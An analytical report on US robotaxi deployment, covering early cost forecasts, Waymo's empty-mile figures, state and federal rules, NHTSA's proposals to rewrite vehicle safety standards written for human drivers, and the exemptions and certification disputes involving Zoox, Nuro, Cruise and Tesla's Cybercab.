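Fagnant and Kockelman based their dates on the industry's predictions and plans. Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted in September 2012 that Americans could experience self-driving cars within five years. Nissan and Volvo intended to have the technology ready for sale by 2020. Fagnant and Kockelman added five years to allow for prices to fall.

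Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years later than Brin had forecast. The forecast of a mass market was less accurate, partly because it assumed a different business model. Fagnant and Kockelman's estimate of the benefits assumed that only one automated vehicle in ten would be shared and that households would own the rest. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox instead run their driverless services with fleets they control.

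Fagnant and Kockelman's figures help explain why. If the technology cost $100,000, a buyer who saved $10 a day on parking and valued travel time at $10 an hour would only break even, and anyone with smaller savings would lose money. At $37,500, that buyer would earn 16% a year, but someone who gained only cheaper fuel and insurance would still lose 12%.

A private car also sits unused most of the time. In Seattle, where people use their cars more than the national average, fewer than 11% of vehicles were in use even at peak times. A robotaxi can spread the cost of its sensors over many passengers a day. An early simulation by the same researchers suggested that one shared vehicle could replace 9 to 13 private ones. Fleets also suit a system that works only in certain areas, because the operator can refuse trips outside them, whereas a car's owner expects to drive it anywhere.

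The price forecast is hard to check for the same reason, since a robotaxi has no sticker price to compare with an ordinary car's. Fagnant and Kockelman expected the technology to add $10,000 to the price of a car five to seven years after its introduction. For later years, they applied the rate at which electric vehicle costs had been falling, 6% to 8% a year. At 8% a year, $10,000 falls to about $2,900 in 15 years, close to the $3,000 in their most optimistic scenario. If the Phoenix service of 2020 counts as the introduction, the forecast puts the added price at $10,000 between 2025 and 2027 and at $3,000 in the early 2040s.

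The forecast also left out much of what a fleet operator pays for. Wang Haojun, the finance chief of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, told Liu's newspaper that a cheaper vehicle alone brings little advantage because charging, insurance, maintenance, parking, mobile data and staff make up a large part of the cost. Driverless fleets still need workers. Waymo's remote staff helped its California vehicles 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, which Hubbard calculated was about four times for every 100 rides. Tesla illustrates Wang's point. Analysts at the Chinese investment bank CICC think its vehicles are cheaper to equip because they rely on cameras instead of laser sensors and detailed maps, yet in June Tesla had far fewer robotaxis in service than Waymo.

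Fagnant and Kockelman's scenario for 10% of the market has 12.7 million automated vehicles. Waymo's 4,000 come to

4,000 ÷ 12,700,000 ≈ 0.03%,

or about one for every 3,200 in the scenario. If each did the work of 13 private cars, they would still amount to only 0.4%. Waymo's planned 20,000 would be 0.16% by simple count.

The savings that Fagnant and Kockelman estimated for a 10% share of automated vehicles have hardly begun. Two-thirds of those savings came from smoother traffic, and they expected little or no effect on traffic if only one vehicle in 200 were automated. Waymo's fleet is about one in 32,000 of the vehicles they counted nationally, although the share is much higher on some streets in San Francisco. Because they gave no date for reaching 10%, today's low share does not show that their scenario was wrong.

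### Miles without passengers

Shared self-driving vehicles also travel empty between passengers. In another early simulation that Fagnant and Kockelman cited, shared vehicles drove 13% of their daily mileage empty when they served 4,100 trips across an imaginary city. The share fell to 10% with several times as many trips, because the next passenger was usually closer.

Waymo's vehicles drive empty far more than those in the simulation. They covered 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and 47.9% of those miles had no rider aboard, according to Hubbard, who used the CPUC's data. The other published totals support this figure. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides averaging 4.25 miles, so 17.3 million miles, or 52% of the total, were with passengers. Waymo therefore drove 1.92 miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with at most 1.15 in the simulation.

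Companies must separately report two kinds of miles that the regulator counts as empty, according to CPUC: those a vehicle drives between finishing one trip and accepting the next, and those it drives to reach a passenger after accepting a trip. Any taxi therefore has to drive some empty miles, and Uber and Lyft drivers also wait for requests and travel to their passengers.

However, driving to pick up passengers can explain only a small part of the 16 million empty miles. Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50% between the second and third quarters, while the number of rides hardly changed. If the distance driven to pick-ups also stayed about the same, about 13 million of the empty miles were driven with no passenger waiting to be picked up.

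The share of miles that Waymos drove empty was slightly higher than usual in the third quarter. *Only 54% of miles traveled by Waymos in California have a passenger*, a study of Waymo's first 1,000 days or so of commercial service there, puts the empty share at 46% over the longer period. An earlier analysis that Hubbard cites found that the share of miles with a passenger rose from 45% to about 58% as the service matured. The latest figures show that about half of that gain has been lost.

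Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that vehicles may have been preparing for new areas, and that the return to freeways may have left them badly spread out. The data fit all three explanations. Waymo drove about 5 million more miles than in the previous quarter, and over 4 million of them were empty. The number of census tracts in its filing also rose from 1,796 to 6,298 after the CPUC approved a larger territory. Outsiders cannot separate the causes because the public filings omit details of individual trips, which the companies claim are confidential. The filings also cover only activity connected with passenger service, as Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs* notes, so they do not record all of Waymo's driving in the state.

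If the share of miles driven empty stays this high as fleets grow, it will reduce the benefit Fagnant and Kockelman expected from reduced congestion. At Waymo's current rate, a robotaxi that replaces a private car for the same trip adds 92% to the mileage. They had allowed for an increase of 20% when self-driving cars reached 10% of the market, and 10% when they reached 90%. The robotaxi may still save parking space.

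### Whether policy or technology set the pace

If state law had been the main barrier to deployment, the largest services should have appeared first in the states with the loosest laws. Arizona partly fits this pattern. Its governor invited companies to test there in 2015, and in 2018 explicitly allowed vehicles with nobody aboard. Phoenix got the first public driverless service in 2020, but Waymo expanded it slowly, and in September 2026 had less than half as many vehicles there as in San Francisco.

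Permissive state laws have not always led to early deployment. A 2017 Texas law allowed automated vehicles to operate without a human driver, but Waymo did not open to the public in Austin until March 2025. Waymo arrived in Nevada more than a decade after the state passed its automated-vehicle law. California requires permits from two agencies, yet it has over half of Waymo's fleet.

Tesla's record in Austin also suggests that permission was not enough for large-scale deployment. Texas allowed the service, and its area covered the whole city, but Tesla had only about 20 unsupervised cars there in June 2026. Liu reported that Musk said Tesla was waiting for a better version of its software before expanding further. Argo AI was also driving without a human driver in Texas and Florida when its backers stopped expecting to make money soon.

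Rules affected where and when companies launched service. Tesla runs most of its robotaxis in Texas and Florida because, according to Kothari, those states have fewer restrictions. Cruise waited seven months for its California permission. On August 14, 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission ruled on Waymo's safety plan for a larger part of the state and for its new Ojai van (CPUC, 2026). By August 19, Waymo had opened the vans to all riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*), and San Diego opened in September. The timing suggests that Waymo was ready and waiting for the state's ruling, though probably for weeks or months rather than years.

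California's larger fleet does not show that strict rules do no harm, because the state also has large, wealthy cities and Waymo's headquarters. Waymo might have had even more vehicles there under looser rules. Arizona's permissive rules may also have helped deployment in other states, a benefit not reflected in Arizona's own vehicle count. Waymo learned to run a driverless service in Phoenix and refined the system there before taking it to other states.

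Comparing states also cannot reveal a barrier that affected all of them. A company develops one driving system for the whole country, and its investors must consider whether the company will be able to sell rides in most of the country. If Fagnant and Kockelman were right that investors need to know the rules early, unclear national rules could have reduced spending on the technology everywhere, including in Arizona and Texas, which would make policy partly responsible for the slow progress there.

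Uncertainty about the rules may have reduced investment, but it did not stop it. General Motors spent billions of dollars on Cruise, and Waymo has borrowed $5 billion, without a national law or a federal standard for automated driving. The main questions about national policy were about as unsettled in 2026 as in 2018, but over those years Waymo grew from a small service around Phoenix to 4,000 vehicles. Better technology explains that growth more easily than a change in the law does. Nobody can know how much more companies would have invested under settled rules, or how much sooner the technology would have been ready.

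Federal rules had a clearer effect on Zoox than on Waymo. Zoox built its cars without a steering wheel or pedals, so it had to offer free rides until NHTSA granted it an exemption. Waymo kept those controls and could charge passengers once a state allowed it.

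## Vehicle safety standards written for human drivers

The federal safety standards that kept Zoox from charging for rides regulate the car itself, and many of their requirements are written for a car with a human driver. They don't forbid a computer to drive.

### How the wording assumes a driver

Federal regulations define the driver as the occupant who sits "immediately behind the steering control system". Read literally, this means that a self-driving car without a steering wheel has no driver, because a computer is not an occupant and no seat is behind a steering wheel. If a standard says that the driver must be able to see a warning light, the manufacturer can't tell whether the car breaks the rule or the rule doesn't apply. Under self-certification, the manufacturer has to decide, and it risks a recall if NHTSA later disagrees.

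The brake standard, number 135, is less ambiguous. It has applied to passenger cars and light trucks since 1995. *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) quotes one clause: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." Service brakes slow the car in ordinary driving. A car with no brake pedal violates this clause no matter how quickly it can stop.

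The same standard raises further problems by requiring a hand or foot control for the parking brake and a brake warning light in the driver's clear view. Its main safety requirement is stopping distance, and the test for it begins when someone applies a specified force to the brake pedal. A car without a pedal might stop well within the permitted distance, but testers could not show this using the official procedure.

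Several other standards were also written with a human driver in mind. One requires a display of the selected gear, and others require systems that defrost and wipe the windshield. The tire standard refers to the driver's side of the car to specify where the label with tire information goes. Other standards cover mirrors, backup cameras and hand-operated controls. The standards require a brake pedal, but NHTSA confirmed that they do not require an accelerator pedal, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*.

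### The Volpe Center's review

In March 2016, DOT published the first systematic search of the standards for explicit or implicit references to a human driver. It was the first of two reviews that DOT's research arm, the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, conducted for *Review of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) for Automated Vehicles*. Volpe found such references in numerous standards, including references to the driver's seating position and to controls and displays that a driver must be able to see or operate.

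A reference to a driver does not always stop a manufacturer from complying, so the researchers also compared the standards with 13 vehicle concepts, ranging from cars with limited automation to driverless vehicles with unusual interiors. They found few barriers for automated vehicles with a nearly conventional design, as Auto Connected Car reported in *Self-driving cars need human controls or new laws for driverless cars* (2016). Only the brake standard and a standard meant to prevent theft and stop parked cars from rolling away posed possible problems for these vehicles. Many more standards posed possible problems for vehicles without manual controls or with a different seating layout.

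The review was preliminary and did not cover state law. According to CLEPA's *US Safety Authority Report on Automated Driving*, NHTSA spokesman Gordon Trowbridge concluded from it that some designs faced relatively few regulatory obstacles, so they needed guidance on operation and a model policy for the states. NHTSA published both that September. It later studied the unconventional designs more closely in a research project that examined 81 standards and produced four volumes.

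### NHTSA's letter to Google

A month before the Volpe review appeared, NHTSA answered the same question about a particular car. Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving project, had written to the agency in November 2015 about a vehicle that its occupants could not drive. He wrote that it was designed to "meet or exceed" the safety standards.

NHTSA's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, replied on February 4, 2016. He reasoned that if no occupant can drive the vehicle, it makes more sense to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", which in Google's car was the self-driving system. This interpretation helped with clauses about what the driver must know or be able to do, because a car can send a warning to its own computer.

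NHTSA's interpretation did not help with clauses that require a particular part. The agency told Google that it could not immediately waive some equipment requirements, including the one for foot-operated brakes, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016). A computer cannot operate a brake by foot, and an interpretation could not change the substance of the requirement, so Google would need an exemption or a new rule to sell the car without a pedal.

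Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation "significant" but said that manufacturers still had to prove that their vehicles met the standards. That is difficult when the official test checks whether a person in the driver's seat can see a light. An account of the letter on Consumer Watchdog's website dismissed the interpretation as "semantics" because it did not allow anyone to start testing cars without steering wheels. This slightly understates its importance, because NHTSA had accepted that a car could have a driver that was not a person and had identified which obstacles it could remove only by changing the rules.

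### Rewriting the standards

In January 2018, NHTSA began by asking the public which standards made it hard to test and certify vehicles with new interiors, and what research would help. In March 2020, it proposed changes to the standards that protect people in a crash, and it finalized the changes in 2022.

The 2022 rule amended 13 standards, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). For that rule, NHTSA had proposed to treat a person in the left front seat as a front passenger if the seat has no steering wheel in front of it, and to require the same protection in a frontal crash, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Issues Rulemaking for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*.

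The rule also defined "manually operated driving controls", a term NHTSA has used in its later proposals. In its letter to Google, NHTSA had treated the computer as the driver. The newer approach depends only on whether the car has controls that a person can drive with. If it has none, the requirements meant to benefit a driver do not apply, and nobody has to decide who the driver is.

NHTSA proposed the 2022 rule under President Trump and finished it under President Biden, and the current proposals rely on its definition. DOT's announcement of its 2026 strategy, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, nonetheless criticizes years of "policy inaction" under Biden. That criticism is stronger for the period after 2022. The 2022 rule changed standards for surviving a crash but not the standards meant to prevent one, including the brake standard.

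In September 2025, NHTSA announced three rulemakings covering four of these standards. CDLLife's *NHTSA wants vehicle safety standards written for human drivers to be updated* quoted NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, as saying that the changes would "reduce costs and enhance safety". NHTSA has since added two more standards to the program. The table shows the program's progress as of early December 2026.

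| Standard | What it assumes | Proposed change for vehicles without manual controls | Date of proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102, gear selection | A driver needs to see which gear is selected | No gear display | March 2026 |
| 103 and 104, windshield defrosting and wiping | A driver looks through the windshield | Exceptions from the requirements | March 2026 |
| 110, tires | The car has a driver's side | More freedom in placing the tire label | April 2026 |
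| 135, brakes | A driver presses a pedal | Braking by systems on board, with the same stopping distances | June 2026 |
| 108, lights | A driver operates the signals | Automatic control of turn signals and hazard lights | October 2026 |
| 101, controls and displays | A driver uses them | None yet | |
| 111, mirrors and backup cameras | A driver looks at them | None yet | |

None of the six proposed changes was final. NHTSA administrator Morrison told a recent workshop that the agency's engineers and lawyers were working on final rules and hoped to issue them soon, according to the Chinese news report *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (凤凰网, 2026).

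On June 3, 2026, NHTSA published 14 final rules that removed obsolete text from its regulations, about 13 months after proposing them, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Those changes were simpler than the ones proposed in March 2026, which would become final in the spring of 2027 at the same pace.

### The brake pedal proposal

The brake proposal is the most substantial of the six. It would require a brake pedal, and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, only in vehicles with manually operated driving controls. Other vehicles would have to brake using onboard systems, and a remote operator's signal could not be the only way to apply the brakes.

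NHTSA would keep the permitted stopping distances but change how testers measure them. In a car with a brake pedal, they would still measure from the point where force reaches the pedal. In a car without one, they would measure from the point where the driving system sends its electronic command, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A car at 60 miles an hour travels 88 feet every second, so a delay of a tenth of a second between the command and the brakes' response would add almost nine feet to the measured stopping distance.

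The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat, because passengers may want to know about a brake fault before they decide whether to ride. NHTSA also asked whether a message in an app might work better. The light would no longer have to come on whenever the parking brake is set, since the driving system itself monitors that brake.

One change would also affect ordinary cars. The current standard requires the parking brake to work by friction because it once doubled as an emergency brake. NHTSA would drop this requirement, which would allow other devices, such as a mechanical lock on the drivetrain. The parking brake would still have to hold the car on a 20% slope for five minutes and stay engaged by mechanical means alone in case the power failed.

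The proposal covers whether a car can stop when its computer commands it to. NHTSA's separate work on standards for driving competence addresses whether the computer gives that command at the right moment. The agency did not decide how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop, or how the car should respond.

NHTSA extended the public comment deadline from July 27 to August 26, 2026, after a request from the law firm Varnum. The pedal requirement remains in force until NHTSA issues a final rule, although some news reports have described it as already gone.

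### Steering wheels, mirrors and lights

On July 9, 2026, Morrison told CNBC that NHTSA would "absolutely" consider ending steering wheel requirements for driverless cars. Morrison said it made no sense to require manual controls in a vehicle that no human would ever drive, as Claims Journal reported in *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). Morrison gave no date or details, and none of the six proposals deals with steering wheels specifically. However, their new exceptions would cover only cars without manual controls, which excludes any car with a steering wheel.

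Mirrors may be a more lasting obstacle. NHTSA wrote in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, its announcement of the brake proposal, that individual exemptions might no longer be necessary once its updates were complete. It also gave the rearview mirror as an example of equipment that a driverless car does not need, but it has not proposed to change the mirror standard. Until it does, a company that leaves out both mirrors and pedals will probably still need an exemption.

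The October proposal on lighting would also let manufacturers fit four to eight cyan lamps that shine steadily while the system is driving and nobody needs to watch the road, according to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. Mercedes-Benz tested similar turquoise lights in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025. The lamps would let police officers and pedestrians tell at a glance that a car was driving itself, but manufacturers would not have to install them.

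### Whether to take the controls out

Developers object to the current standards partly because they must pay for pedals, steering wheels and mirrors that nobody will use. However, these parts cost little compared with an automated vehicle's sensors and computers, and the vehicle is only one of a robotaxi operator's many expenses. The savings alone would probably not determine whether a service makes money.

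Saving space is a better reason to leave out the driver's controls. In a converted conventional car, the driver's seat and controls take up room that a passenger could use. Zoox's vehicle has four inward-facing seats, according to ABC News in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Tesla's Cybercab has only two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Neither design makes much sense with a full set of driver's controls.

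Developers, including Google, also argue that controls can be dangerous when nobody is supposed to use them. NHTSA's proposal reflects a similar concern that a passenger who steps on a brake pedal, by accident or on purpose, might override the driving system in moving traffic.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) represents the officials who run driver licensing, vehicle registration and traffic enforcement in the United States and Canada. In August 2026, it urged NHTSA to preserve manual brakes, chiefly for emergencies. AAMVA wants police officers and firefighters to be able to get into an automated vehicle that has broken down and operate it, as they have always been able to do with other cars. It also wants NHTSA to settle how a passenger's stop control would work with the main brakes before letting companies remove the brake pedal.

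NHTSA's July 2026 letter to developers about obstructed emergency crews supports AAMVA's concern, but a brake pedal would do little to solve that problem. A firefighter who finds a stalled robotaxi blocking a street entrance needs to move it, which takes steering and power. If emergency access is the aim, NHTSA would do better to require a way to move the vehicle, which need not involve controls a passenger can reach.

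AAMVA has a stronger case about passengers. The proposal would let a company remove the pedal without having to give passengers another way to stop the car. NHTSA intends to deal with bad designs through its power over safety defects for now, and through new standards later. But it can't use its power over defects until someone discovers one, perhaps in a crash. A short requirement for a stop control could give passengers a way to stop the car without bringing back the pedal, although NHTSA would have to decide whether the car should brake at once or first find a safe place to pull over.

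### What the standards held back

Waymo could build its fleet of 4,000 vehicles under the existing standards because the cars have steering wheels and pedals. The brake proposal would change little for them, since cars with manual controls would still need a brake pedal. Waymo's parent company had once hoped to build cars without manual controls, but giving up that design probably delayed it little. Google asked NHTSA about the standards in 2015, and Waymo did not offer driverless rides to the general public until October 2020. A car with a pedal could legally meet the federal standards throughout those years, so the pedal requirement can't explain why the driving system took so long.

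The standards cost companies more if they designed a new kind of vehicle. General Motors stopped work on the Origin, an automated vehicle without certain manual controls, in 2024. Transport Topics attributes the decision partly to uncertainty about the regulations, but it is hard to tell how much they contributed because General Motors also stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that year for commercial reasons. Zoox had carried more than half a million people by the time NHTSA exempted its vehicles in July 2026. The company lost fares and perhaps some investment, though it was able to test its service on the public.

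Waymo's growth shows that the standards left one workable route open, but it is unclear how many companies would have chosen designs that the standards prohibited. Covington counted nearly forty comments to NHTSA about outdated provisions in the standards, and some commenters said the requirements for manual controls might hinder the development of automated vehicles. A small company may have found it harder than Waymo to raise money for a design that it could not legally sell. Even so, the standards restricted the design of automated vehicles much more than they limited Americans' ability to ride in them.

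Tesla is testing how restrictive the standards are. It certified that its Cybercab meets them, without applying for an exemption, although the car has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors. In September 2026, the week Tesla began carrying passengers in Cybercabs in Austin, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how the company had certified the car. Tesla obtained an extension until October 30 to answer, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported no further news of the inquiry as of December 3.

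If Tesla has found a valid way to certify the car, the standards were a weaker barrier than Google, the Volpe researchers and NHTSA believed. If it has not, NHTSA could order a recall, and adding a brake pedal would require physical changes to the cars, not just a software update. Tesla has meanwhile extended the Cybercab service to Dallas and plans to start in Miami on December 10.

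## Exemptions from the standards and the limit of 2,500 vehicles

Tesla claims that its Cybercab already meets the safety standards. A company that acknowledges its vehicle doesn't meet a standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption. Exemptions for sale and commercial use are usually limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. The law sets no limit on the number of vehicles exempted for research and demonstrations, but NHTSA has used this kind of exemption to let a company carry passengers only if it didn't charge them.

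### How a maker gets a commercial exemption

NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* explains the procedure for commercial exemptions, known as Part 555 after the regulation that governs it. The maker must show that it qualifies on at least one of four legal grounds:

1. Complying would cause the maker substantial economic hardship, and it has tried in good faith to comply.
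2. The exemption would help it develop or test a new safety feature that protects people at least as well as the standard does.
3. The exemption would help it develop or test a low-emission vehicle without lowering safety unreasonably.
4. Complying would prevent it from selling a vehicle that is, overall, at least as safe as one that meets the standards.

NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest. Under the U.S. Code, the limit of 2,500 vehicles applies to every ground except hardship, which is open only to makers that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in their latest year of production. As a subsidiary of Amazon, Zoox would find hardship difficult to prove.

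Zoox based its application on equal overall safety. A company that applies on this basis must identify each requirement its vehicle fails, provide any test results showing how far short it falls, and explain what makes up for the difference. If the car has no brake pedal, the company might show that it stops in the same distance when the computer brakes.

The standards do not test driving, so a vehicle could match a compliant car on every point they cover and still drive badly. NHTSA considers driving mainly when it decides whether an exemption is in the public interest and what conditions to attach. It suggests, but does not require, that applicants describe their system's test miles, injuries, safety case, and handling of police and construction zones.

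NHTSA announces each application it receives and publishes it without the parts the company claims are confidential. The agency invites public comment at once if the application is complete, or later if it needs more information. It then grants or denies the request and publishes its reasons. A company whose request is denied may apply again with new evidence.

NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption, and it now plans to put many of them in a separate "operational authorization" that it can revise. A company might start in one city at low speeds and later ask to add places or capabilities without applying for a new exemption.

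A hardship exemption lasts up to three years, and any other exemption lasts up to two. The maker may build the vehicles only during this period, but they may stay on the road afterward under the same terms. If the maker applies for renewal at least 60 days before the period ends, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides. The agency can end an exemption early if it no longer serves the public interest or if the maker obtained it with false information.

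The law caps the number of exempt vehicles "to be sold", but a robotaxi company usually keeps its vehicles. NHTSA therefore counts vehicles that a company leases out or operates commercially toward the cap. It reads the word "sale" in the equal-safety ground just as broadly, which allows a company that sells no vehicles to qualify for an exemption. A robotaxi operator that relies on this broad reading to qualify would find it awkward to dispute it for the cap.

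### Exemptions for research and demonstrations

A separate section of the U.S. Code lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for purposes such as research, demonstrations, training and racing, on whatever terms the agency considers necessary. From 2016 through 2024, NHTSA exempted 347 imported automated vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states, according to NHTSA's (2025) letter approving Zoox's demonstration.

For historical reasons, NHTSA had used this power only for vehicles built abroad, so an American company could import a driverless shuttle for a demonstration more easily than it could build one. In April 2025 the agency pointed out that the law has no requirement about where a vehicle is built, and it opened the program to American-built vehicles.

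### Nuro and General Motors

Nuro, a California company, received the first commercial exemption for an automated vehicle. Its R2 was a small electric delivery vehicle that carried goods but no people and went no faster than 25 miles an hour. Nuro applied in October 2018 under the provision for low-emission vehicles. In February 2020, NHTSA exempted the R2 from requirements for mirrors, a windshield and part of the backup camera's operation, and allowed up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. The agency required Nuro to report on the R2's performance and to reach out to the communities where it would run.

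Nuro's exemption was a relatively easy case. Its vehicle carried no people, so it didn't need mirrors, and it was slow and light, so it was less likely to kill someone in a crash. Nuro's fleet also stayed far below the limit of 2,500 vehicles.

General Motors had a harder case, because its vehicles would carry passengers at ordinary city speeds. It first applied in January 2018 for a version of the Chevrolet Bolt without a steering wheel or pedals, but withdrew the petition in 2020. It applied again in February 2022 for the Cruise Origin, a robotaxi whose passengers would sit facing each other. NHTSA asked for public comment that summer but never announced a decision. General Motors gave up the Origin in July 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty and the lower cost of using the next Bolt, and later withdrew the petition.

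NHTSA's silence was only partly to blame. During the last several months of the wait, Cruise was dealing with the aftermath of its October 2023 crash in San Francisco and had lost its California permits, so a quick approval would have been hard to defend. But NHTSA had already had the petition for about 20 months when the crash happened.

### Zoox

Zoox initially certified that its vehicle met every standard, as Tesla is doing now. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2023, inspected two of the vehicles, and reported several apparent violations in December 2024, according to the agency's document closing the case. In a letter to the agency, Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under a "reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It nonetheless asked for a demonstration exemption on June 5, 2025, and received one 60 days later.

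Under the conditions of the exemption, Zoox could not keep any fares. It could operate at most 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of driving, supplied safety data and met with NHTSA. Its vehicles had to stay on approved roads, with speed limits of no more than 25 miles an hour in San Francisco and 45 around Las Vegas, and they could not run in heavy rain, thick fog or winds above 25 miles an hour. A trained employee had to be ready at all times to stop any vehicle remotely. Zoox had to report a crash within one business day. It had five business days to report a vehicle stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. It also had to remove or cover any label stating that the vehicle met all federal standards.

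Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on August 22, 2025, and answered NHTSA's further questions in January 2026. NHTSA opened a 30-day comment period on March 11. The 201 days between the application and the comment period were well over half of the total wait.

The American Council of the Blind, in *Support for Zoox's petition* (2026), and the R Street Institute (2026), a think tank that favors limited government, backed Zoox's application. TTD (2026), a coalition of transport unions, urged NHTSA to deny it and write federal rules for all automated vehicles instead. The unions also wanted NHTSA to require data on every significant malfunction and remote intervention.

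NHTSA announced the grant on July 30, 2026. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes it as the first commercial exemption for a passenger-carrying automated vehicle without manual controls. NHTSA (2026) lists the exemption as covering parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, wipers, lights and rear visibility. Two of the eight protect people in a crash. NHTSA separately plans to revise their sun visor and warning label requirements, so the exemption may concern items like these more than crash protection.

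Zoox can now charge fares, but many of the earlier conditions remain. Baker Donelson lists trained remote staff, limits on driving in bad weather and monthly reports, and says NHTSA must be able to halt the whole fleet if it finds an imminent danger. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public and that all remote operators must be in the United States. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison told the publication that the vehicle's systems exceeded what the standards would require, but that the agency still wanted to ensure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". The exemption therefore rests on a judgment about the vehicle's equipment, and NHTSA is using the conditions to monitor how the vehicle drives.

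| Vehicle | Exemption sought | Application | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro R2 | Commercial | October 2018 | Granted, February 2020 | About 15 months |
| Cruise Origin | Commercial | February 2022 | Withdrawn without a decision, 2024 | More than two years |
| Zoox robotaxi | Demonstration | June 5, 2025 | Granted, August 4, 2025 | 60 days |
| Zoox robotaxi | Commercial | August 22, 2025 | Granted, July 30, 2026 | 342 days |

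NHTSA can evidently decide faster than it did for General Motors, but two grants to one company are weak evidence that it will keep doing so. Robomart's petition for a low-speed driverless vehicle is pending.

### What the cap allows

Zoox may deploy up to 5,000 vehicles in all, because its limit of 2,500 applies to each of two years. NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, sets the limit at 2,500 vehicles "annually for two years". The statute counts vehicles in any 12-month period, and Zoox had requested 2,500 for each such period, according to NHTSA's request for comments (NHTSA, 2026). TTNews' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* also gives the total as 5,000.

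Zoox has said its factory in Hayward, California, will be able to build 10,000 vehicles a year at full scale. At that rate, the factory would use up a year's allowance in three months, and the whole exemption would cover six months of production.

Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so the cap equals

2,500 ÷ 16,000,000 ≈ 0.016%,

or one vehicle in every 6,400. A company that could add only 2,500 a year would need eight years to build the fleet of 20,000 that Waymo plans, and some of the first vehicles would wear out before it finished. If a robotaxi lasted five years, its fleet could never exceed 12,500.

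However, the cap allows more driving than these numbers suggest. Judging from their mileage in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's California vehicles each drive roughly 60,000 miles a year, about five times as far as a typical private car. At that rate, 2,500 robotaxis would drive 150 million miles a year.

### Proposals to raise the cap

In its 2016 policy, DOT listed a wider exemption power, covering more vehicles for longer terms, among the new authorities that Congress might give NHTSA. Carmakers and policy analysts pressed Congress for the same changes in 2017. That year, both chambers took up bills that would have raised the cap in steps.

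| Proposal | Annual cap for each maker | Highest cap as a share of US sales |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | 2,500 | 0.016% |
| House bill, 2017 | 25,000, then 50,000, then 100,000 | 0.63% |
| Senate bill, 2017 | 15,000, then 40,000, then 80,000 | 0.50% |
| 2026 proposal | 90,000 | 0.56% |

The House bill would also have extended the normal term of an exemption from two years to four. None of the proposals has become law. Even the lowest starting figure, the Senate's 15,000, would cover every vehicle Zoox plans to build. The higher figures make sense for a carmaker that wants to mass-produce a vehicle without controls, perhaps for sale to private buyers.

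### Tesla's Cybercab

NHTSA opened its audit of the Cybercab's certification on September 3, 2026, the day Tesla put the car into commercial service in Austin. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to the agency's opening notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Investigators are examining the process and data behind the certification, including how much it relied on Tesla's decision that some standards do not apply to the car.

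Tesla might argue that a mirror requirement does not apply because the car has no human driver to use the mirror. That argument is much weaker for the foot-operated brake requirement. NHTSA said existing standards stay in force until it finishes rewriting them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

NHTSA then ordered Tesla to answer under oath, with $139 million at stake (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but the public version of its response contains no information, according to Rivers (2026) in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which standards Tesla considers inapplicable. NHTSA had announced no finding by early December.

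The contrast with Zoox is awkward for NHTSA. Zoox petitioned the agency and won approval in July, while Tesla certified its own car (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Zoox waited almost a year, went through public comment and accepted conditions on where and how its vehicles drive. Tesla avoided all of that and could charge fares from the first day. If the audit of Tesla takes as long as the one into Zoox did, other companies may conclude that they are better off certifying their own vehicles and defending the decision later.

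The audit covers well under 2,500 Cybercabs, so the cap does not yet explain Tesla's choice, but it could soon matter. Tesla aims to start delivering Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). An exemption would limit those sales, and would rule them out if NHTSA attached the condition it imposed on Zoox.

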